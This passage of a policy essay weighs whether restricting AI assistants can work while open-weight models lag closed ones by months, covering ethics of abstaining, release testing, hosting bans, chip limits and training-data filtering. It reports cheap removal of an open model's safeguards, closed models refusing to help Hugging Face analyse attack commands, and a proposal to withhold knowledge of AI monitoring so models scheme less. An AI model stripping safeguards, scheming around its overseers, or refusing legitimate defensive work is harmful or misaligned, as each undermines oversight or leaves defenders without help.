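Commey also warns that the lag between releases is not the same as how long a user has to wait. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so the company's staff used the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The open model was already better for that job. If an existing open model meets a user's needs, that user doesn't have to wait, however far the model is behind the frontier.

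### Reducing how many people use assistants

An agreement would reduce use substantially only if open models were worse than what most people want. If a task stays equally hard, open models' lag behind closed ones must be longer than the time since closed models first became good enough at it. The lag would have to be more than 17 months for today's open models to be worse than what ChatGPT's users had in July 2025, and longer still if the models of 2023 or 2024 would have satisfied most of those users. The required lag grows by a month every month, while the actual lag has stayed roughly stable.

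A task that doesn't get harder over time has what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer years behind the leader can offer a digit reader that is just as useful. Leaders sometimes keep their customers anyway, for example by building a model into software that people already use. Under a restriction agreement, they would have to remove the assistant from that software.

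In competitive work, where a slightly better model can decide who wins, the agreement lowers the standard that an open model has to meet. Pilz and colleagues give trading, law and entertainment as examples of such work. A lawyer whose opponent has the best closed model can't settle for one from last spring. But if the agreement takes the best model away from both of them, last spring's model is as good as anything the other side has.

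Programmers who delegate increasingly long jobs would notice almost any lag, but only a very long one would make them prefer having no assistant. Many of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its successor came out in February 2025, so even with a lag of nearly two years, they would have a model about as capable as one they once chose to use.

### Keeping the most capable systems free of human models

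A developer with this aim can tolerate good open assistants as long as restricted systems stay well ahead of them. The lag has to last, so a one-off delay is no use. If the lag is constant, so is the ratio between the lengths of the tasks that the two kinds of system can do. The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues and assumes that the best restricted system can do tasks that take a person 27 hours.

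| Lag | Ratio of task lengths | Longest tasks for the open assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 2 | 12.5 hours |
| 12 months | about 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 | 16 minutes |

The figures for 12 and 24 months are extrapolations and are probably too high for the past two years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At Mozilla's slower doubling time of 5.5 months, a 12-month lag gives a ratio of 4.5 and a 24-month lag gives 21.

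The ratios also apply only to technical work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Restricted systems would do that kind of work, so the comparison is fair for them, but progress in understanding people may have been slower.

Nobody knows how large a lead would be enough. With a twofold lead, the open assistant can do in December roughly what the best restricted system could do in August, and it can also model people. That would hardly reassure someone who accepts Kumar and Garrabrant's argument. A tenfold lead seems a more reasonable minimum, and it would require a lag of about a year at the current rate of progress.

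Even a large lead helps only against some dangers. Suppose the danger is an AI that can run a week-long hacking campaign and also deceive the target company's staff. Open assistants will reach that level one lag after restricted systems can do the technical part, whether the ratio is two or a hundred, so the agreement only delays the danger. A lasting lead is more valuable if restricted systems can defend people against the weaker assistants.

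Pilz and colleagues think that leading models could help in this way, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where a very good model might not find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker one designed. Restricted systems might also defend poorly against manipulation. Such a system might repair a server that an open assistant was attacking, but it would be a poor judge of whether the assistant was manipulating the server's administrator, because its developers had tried to keep it from understanding people.

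A lead may last because the efficiency gains that let a follower match last year's best model also let the leader build a better one. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Leading developers have also raised their spending faster than everyone else. A restriction agreement could weaken this advantage, because income from assistants helps pay for the leaders' computing hardware.

Automated AI research might widen the lag between closed developers and open-weight models. According to Mowshowitz, METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Restricted systems could do much of that research, so a closed developer might pull further ahead without selling any assistants. Many people who want to restrict assistants would find that outcome alarming for other reasons.

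### Not being the supplier

A company might accept that people will use assistants but still not want to provide them. Critics will say that refusing is pointless because its customers will get much the same thing elsewhere. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" examines this sort of argument (Glover, 2003, Polish edition).

Glover begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but correctly points out that someone else would otherwise take the job. If that excuse is good, a contract killer can use it too. But anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as Glover does, will find it hard to rebut.

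Glover first answers the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one person's lunch. A week later they return, feeling guilty, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

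The principle is a good answer to a company that excuses itself because it has only a few percent of the market, but it doesn't answer the objection that if one company forgoes a general-purpose assistant, open-weight models will take its place.

For that case, Glover looks at side effects. The scientist who refuses could do more useful research instead. Refusing might also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job while disapproving of it may get used to lying. Some of these effects feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals. He admits that side effects won't always justify refusing. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other job offers might be right to accept.

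Glover adds that the case would be different for someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell. A leading AI developer's position is more like Russell's. If OpenAI stopped selling ChatGPT because it thought assistants that understand people were dangerous, governments and other developers would notice, and a few might follow. The excuse also works only if open models replace all of the lost use. If 60% of it moved to open models, OpenAI would have prevented the other 40%.

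The same reasoning can support staying in the business. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, considers people who take a lucrative but morally controversial job to give the money away. If someone else would have done the job anyway, they add little harm, but their donations would not otherwise have been made. A company could likewise sell assistants and spend the profits on safety research. Glover's point about bad faith seems relevant, because a company that lives on the income from assistants has a strong motive to keep believing this argument.

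Perhaps the company doesn't care whether its refusal changes anything. Glover calls this attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture, which urged people to take no part in lies even if lies came to dominate the world. Glover is sceptical of this principle. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller will shoot the other one. A traveller who refuses avoids killing anyone, but nineteen people die who could have been saved.

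Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept. In his view, people lose their integrity if they treat their horror at the act as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other things. Glover replies that people can reasonably decide that some of their moral feelings are mistaken, like an atheist who still feels guilty about missing church. He also thinks we confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing with what they do.

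Refusing to sell assistants is easier to defend than the traveller's refusal, because no one obviously dies as a result. If the open replacement is nearly as good and no more harmful, former customers lose little, and the company stays out of something it believes is wrong. But if they all move to more harmful assistants, they suffer so that the company can stay out of it. A company that only wants to avoid taking part can therefore ignore the lag, but it can't entirely ignore how safe the substitute is.

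Fairness may give a developer another reason to stop, but only after others have stopped. Glover points out that if one person stops pushing a car, the others have to push harder, whereas nobody finds it harder to vote because someone else stayed at home. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the essay, replies that people who care about fairness object to shirking even when it burdens nobody. In any case, breaking a restriction agreement is more like abandoning the car, because each company that does so makes the others' sacrifice less useful.

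Later philosophers have mostly discussed individuals, such as shoppers and voters. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues that expected consequences often can't explain why a person should cooperate, because the chance that one person's choice matters is too small. This problem is much smaller for a company with a billion users. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that an objection to taking part in something harmful isn't enough on its own, and that one first needs an account of how a single person's act is useful. By that standard, a company that gives up assistants should be able to explain what its refusal might contribute, even if it only sets an example.

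### The threshold for each aim

Most of the required lags in this table are rough judgements. The last column assumes that open models are three to ten months behind.

| Aim | Lag required | Does today's lag meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a dangerous capability | Longer than the time needed to prepare, less any advance warning; perhaps one to three years | Usually not, though a few extra months may help |
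| Reduce everyday use | At least 17 months, growing by a month every month | No, and existing open models are already good enough |
| Reduce use for work that keeps getting harder | Probably more than two years | No, though users would lose the longest jobs |
| Keep the most capable systems free of human models | About a year, if a tenfold lead is enough, for as long as the danger lasts | No, the lead is between two and seven times |
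| Not be the supplier | None | Yes, unless the company has released open weights itself |

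## What an agreement would have to cover to reach open releases

The current lag between closed and open models is too short for most of these aims. Supporters of a restriction agreement would therefore want it to bind the developers of open models, or the companies that run those models, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

No addition to an agreement can bring back weights that people have already copied, and the copies are hard to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, explains that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only when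 an independent developer recognised the original. A wider agreement could therefore at most stop openly available models from becoming more capable, or make existing ones harder to use.

### Signing up the open developers

The obvious way to extend the agreement to open releases is to ask Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Meta, Google and other developers of open-weight models to sign it too. They would promise not to release better assistants, and the best open model would remain roughly as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nearly all of them would have to join, because a single capable developer that refused could keep improving open models.

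Most of the leading open developers are Chinese, so an agreement's reach depends heavily on Beijing. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help the companies bear heavy losses. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described the approach as a mix of cheap exports and ties that are hard to break. The committee's chairmen are hawkish about China and were looking for evidence of such a plan. Still, a government that has given this order seems unlikely to welcome a voluntary halt.

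There are some signs that China could become less open with its models. Several Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence, and the committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, the models openly available outside China would improve more slowly, even without an agreement. But Beijing's motive would presumably be commercial or strategic, so Chinese companies could keep building assistants for people in China and sell access abroad whenever it suited them.

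No Chinese developer or official seems to have offered to stop open releases for safety reasons. Beijing probably could stop them, since its 2023 rules on generative AI already apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that those rules mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. Dario Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-designed biological weapons, because it would suffer from them too. Its reasons to cooperate on limiting chatbots are less clear.

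### Testing models before release

A government could also forbid developers to publish weights above some level of capability, or make them wait. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that let a developer release a model more openly as the developer produces better evidence that the risks are under control. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later.

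If open models are four months behind and a compulsory wait delays every release by another eight, the lag becomes a year, which was the rough minimum for keeping restricted systems ten times ahead. During those eight months, though, the developer could sell the same model as a closed assistant unless the agreement also forbade that. A capability limit can't lower the floor, because if it is set below the level of today's open models, people will keep using those models.

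American rules have so far mostly not covered open models. The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models exempts them, although Mitchell (2026) reported in August, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that officials were thinking of including them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill covers only models that a company hosts, because nobody can build a kill switch into a downloaded file. He thinks legislators have to choose between letting anyone upload any model they like and dealing with catastrophic risks.

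The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that small models fall below this threshold, as do cheap modifications that remove a model's safeguards. Bot Mutiny cites the House report's estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Testers would need to find out what a model can do after someone has tampered with it.

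A more basic problem for a restriction agreement is that these schemes test for the wrong things. Amodei wants tests for hacking, biology and misalignment, and an assistant that was merely very good at understanding people might pass all of them. The agreement would need its own test of that ability, and no accepted test exists.

Testing also takes time. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, has mocked the idea as "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same rules, pulled ahead.

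### Duties on the companies that run models

Most people who lost ChatGPT would turn to an open model on some company's servers. If an agreement barred companies from hosting assistants, these people would be left with the much weaker models that run on their own computers. Unlike a limit on releases, a hosting ban would also affect models that are already out, since the large ones need a rack of expensive chips to run. It is probably the most effective measure available for reducing everyday use.

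A rule covering companies that host open-weight models would be awkward to write. Kimi K3 uses the same weights to fix software and to talk with people about their divorces, so a host that removed the model to end its use as an assistant would also lose the programming tool. The host could instead keep the model and block personal conversations, but it would then have to read everybody's messages, and a request for help with a letter to an estranged brother might still get through as a writing task.

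The rule would also have to apply almost everywhere, because a server in another country works nearly as well as one at home. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative mostly push people towards services that nobody monitors. He cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that some employees break workplace bans, but not how many, since the survey counts a company with one offender the same as a company with a thousand.

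Gomes would rather put the controls in the chips, which could verify what they were running and limit unapproved jobs. These controls might eventually cover private servers too. But the chips people already own would remain a problem, and many people would object to a processor that reports how they use it.

### Rules for buyers

Procurement rules are much easier to pass. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Suppliers would have to know what was in the software they bought, so the committees also want an "AI bill of materials", roughly a list of ingredients.

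The burden falls on companies that have to switch models. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The administration has discussed a milder measure that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions.

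This has little to do with assistants, since a contractor that gives up Alibaba's Qwen can install an American open model that understands people equally well. The committees also want the government to help build better American open models. In August the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called for the world to adopt them (Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)), and in September Congress advanced a bill to promote them (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). If these efforts work, the open models available to anyone will be more capable, especially for people who currently avoid Chinese ones.

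### Chips and copying

Limits on chips and distillation slow open developers down but don't forbid open releases. They bind chip sellers and people who copy closed models. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that it comes within a few months of the frontier because of distillation.

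The earlier catch-up model gives a rough idea of how much such limits could achieve. Chips mostly affect *a*, the speed at which open developers improve through their own work. Distillation is part of *k*, which measures how much they gain from being behind. If the frontier advances by one unit a month, the lag settles at (1 − *a*)/*k* months. The table starts from *a* = 0.5 and a lag of four months.

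| Policy | *a* | *k* | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 months |
| Chip limits halve *a* | 0.25 | 0.125 | 6 months |
| Distillation limits halve *k* | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 8 months |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 12 months |

Halving *k* is optimistic, because open developers also learn from published research and from seeing what sells. The lag would also grow slowly. After one year with both limits in place, the lag would be only about eight months.

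These limits would therefore be most useful to someone who wants restricted systems to stay well ahead. They would do little to reduce everyday use, because existing open models are good enough for it.

Enforcement is also incomplete. Gomes describes one network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In April 2026 the White House promised to help American companies identify large-scale distillation (PBS, 2026). Advocates of open models worry that treating distillation as theft could restrict developers who never copied anything (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

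### Training open models that don't understand people

Perhaps open developers could keep publishing models but leave out the unwanted ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about the risky parts of biology. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged for the last stage, and those it classified as harmless were kept. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

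The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics, but O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tested survived an attack that combined such prompts with further training.

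Later results are mixed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively trained a one-billion-parameter model against medical knowledge as well as filtering it out. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the durability of the original result and argue that it came more from how the models' parameters happened to be scaled than from the missing knowledge.

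Even if filtering training data works well for biology, it is much harder to filter out what teaches a model about people. Dangerous biology appears in a small share of documents and has its own vocabulary. Some developers have an even clearer boundary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. There is no equivalent list of data to exclude for human psychology. Novels, product reviews and bug reports from irritated customers all contain evidence about what people want and how they react. A developer who removed all such evidence would be left with equations, measurements and bare code. A model trained on what remained might be a good restricted system, but it could hardly hold a conversation.

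Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can separate a harmful ability from a closely related useful one. They also warn that models can work out general knowledge from scattered hints, and nearly all human writing contains many hints about humans.

A narrower target might be feasible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests removing material about how developers test and monitor AI models from training data, which might make a model worse at scheming against them. Such a model could still help with a cover letter but would know less about its overseers, which would partly address Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about systems that can predict which loopholes their overseers will miss. The assistant would still have some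 model of its users.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that filtering methods can also remove a historical event or a political viewpoint.

Users could also easily restore a model's understanding of people. Someone who wants 300 million tokens of specialised virology has to search for them, but the same amount of text about people is roughly 2,500 novels, and free online libraries have far more than that. Most users wouldn't need to do this, because they could download an older, unfiltered model.

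### The ban that Washington considered

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, senior officials in the Trump administration debated how far to go against Chinese open models. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The cloud ban might have had limited effect, because a permissive licence lets companies use a model without paying its developer or having a contract with it. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one.

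Technology companies objected. In the letter of 24 July that Nvidia published, the signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for computing power, shared datasets and testing tools instead. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, which joined late. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

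Anthropic did not sign. In his reply three days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not make anyone safer, because terrorists and criminal hackers rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He asked for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, with exemptions for weaker ones. He added that the testing requirement would have to be global and would therefore need China's agreement.

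The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. That is compatible with Amodei's statement, since limits on chips and distillation are restrictions on Chinese rivals, but critics' suspicion is understandable. Sacks and others warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the biggest companies. The other side, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, had its own commercial interest in open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money.

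The administration backed away from a ban and instead tried to make American models more competitive. It kept accusing Moonshot of copying while defending open weights in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Officials also planned to discourage the use of Chinese models through procurement rules, blacklist threats and public pressure (Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026)). The main arguments in this dispute were about hacking, biological weapons, China and market power. None of them was that open models should be restricted because they understand people, so supporters of a restriction agreement would have to introduce that argument.

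### The case for keeping the floor high

People who defend open weights think the floor is good because it guarantees that no company or government can take a capable assistant away from everyone, as the American government did with Fable 5 in a single evening. A restriction agreement looks worrying to them because a handful of companies would decide what a billion people may use.

They also make more practical arguments. Open models let many companies compete to run and adapt the same model, which lowers prices and makes it easier to leave a bad supplier. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep patients' records there. Researchers can study a model's internals in ways that no closed developer allows. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Casper and colleagues, who take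 the risks seriously, agree that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.

Defenders against cyberattacks need good models too, as Hugging Face found when closed ones refused to help it.

For many countries, open weights are also the only realistic route to an AI system that a foreign company can't switch off. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of them offered the chips AI needs. A government without such data centres can still download a small model and adapt it to local needs. In the United States, according to Axios's summary, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argue that spreading AI widely protects people from a few powerful gatekeepers.

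Critics have answers to most of this, some stronger than others. Amodei doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence would take years even if everything went well. There are examples on both sides in cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

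thezvi objects to the comparison with open-source software. Software becomes safer when many people read the code and fix mistakes, but nobody can read a list of a trillion numbers in that way. This is a good reply to the slogan that openness means security, though it doesn't touch the researchers who learn things by experimenting on the weights.

As Gomes acknowledges, a country that runs somebody else's model still can't train its own, and this weakens the argument from national independence. The House chairmen go further and say that Chinese models create dependence on Beijing. But a downloaded model keeps working after its developer stops cooperating, so the user depends on Beijing mostly for the next version. That seems much better than depending on a foreign company for every reply.

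Supporters of a restriction agreement could accept much of the case for openness by allowing open releases of restricted systems. Programmers, mathematicians, companies defending their networks and countries that want their own engineering tools would keep most of the benefits. The arguments for privacy and freedom from gatekeepers are harder to satisfy because they are strongest for personal conversations. Someone who wants to talk about a divorce has more reason than a programmer to want a model that runs on their own machine, where nobody else can read the conversation or withdraw the model.
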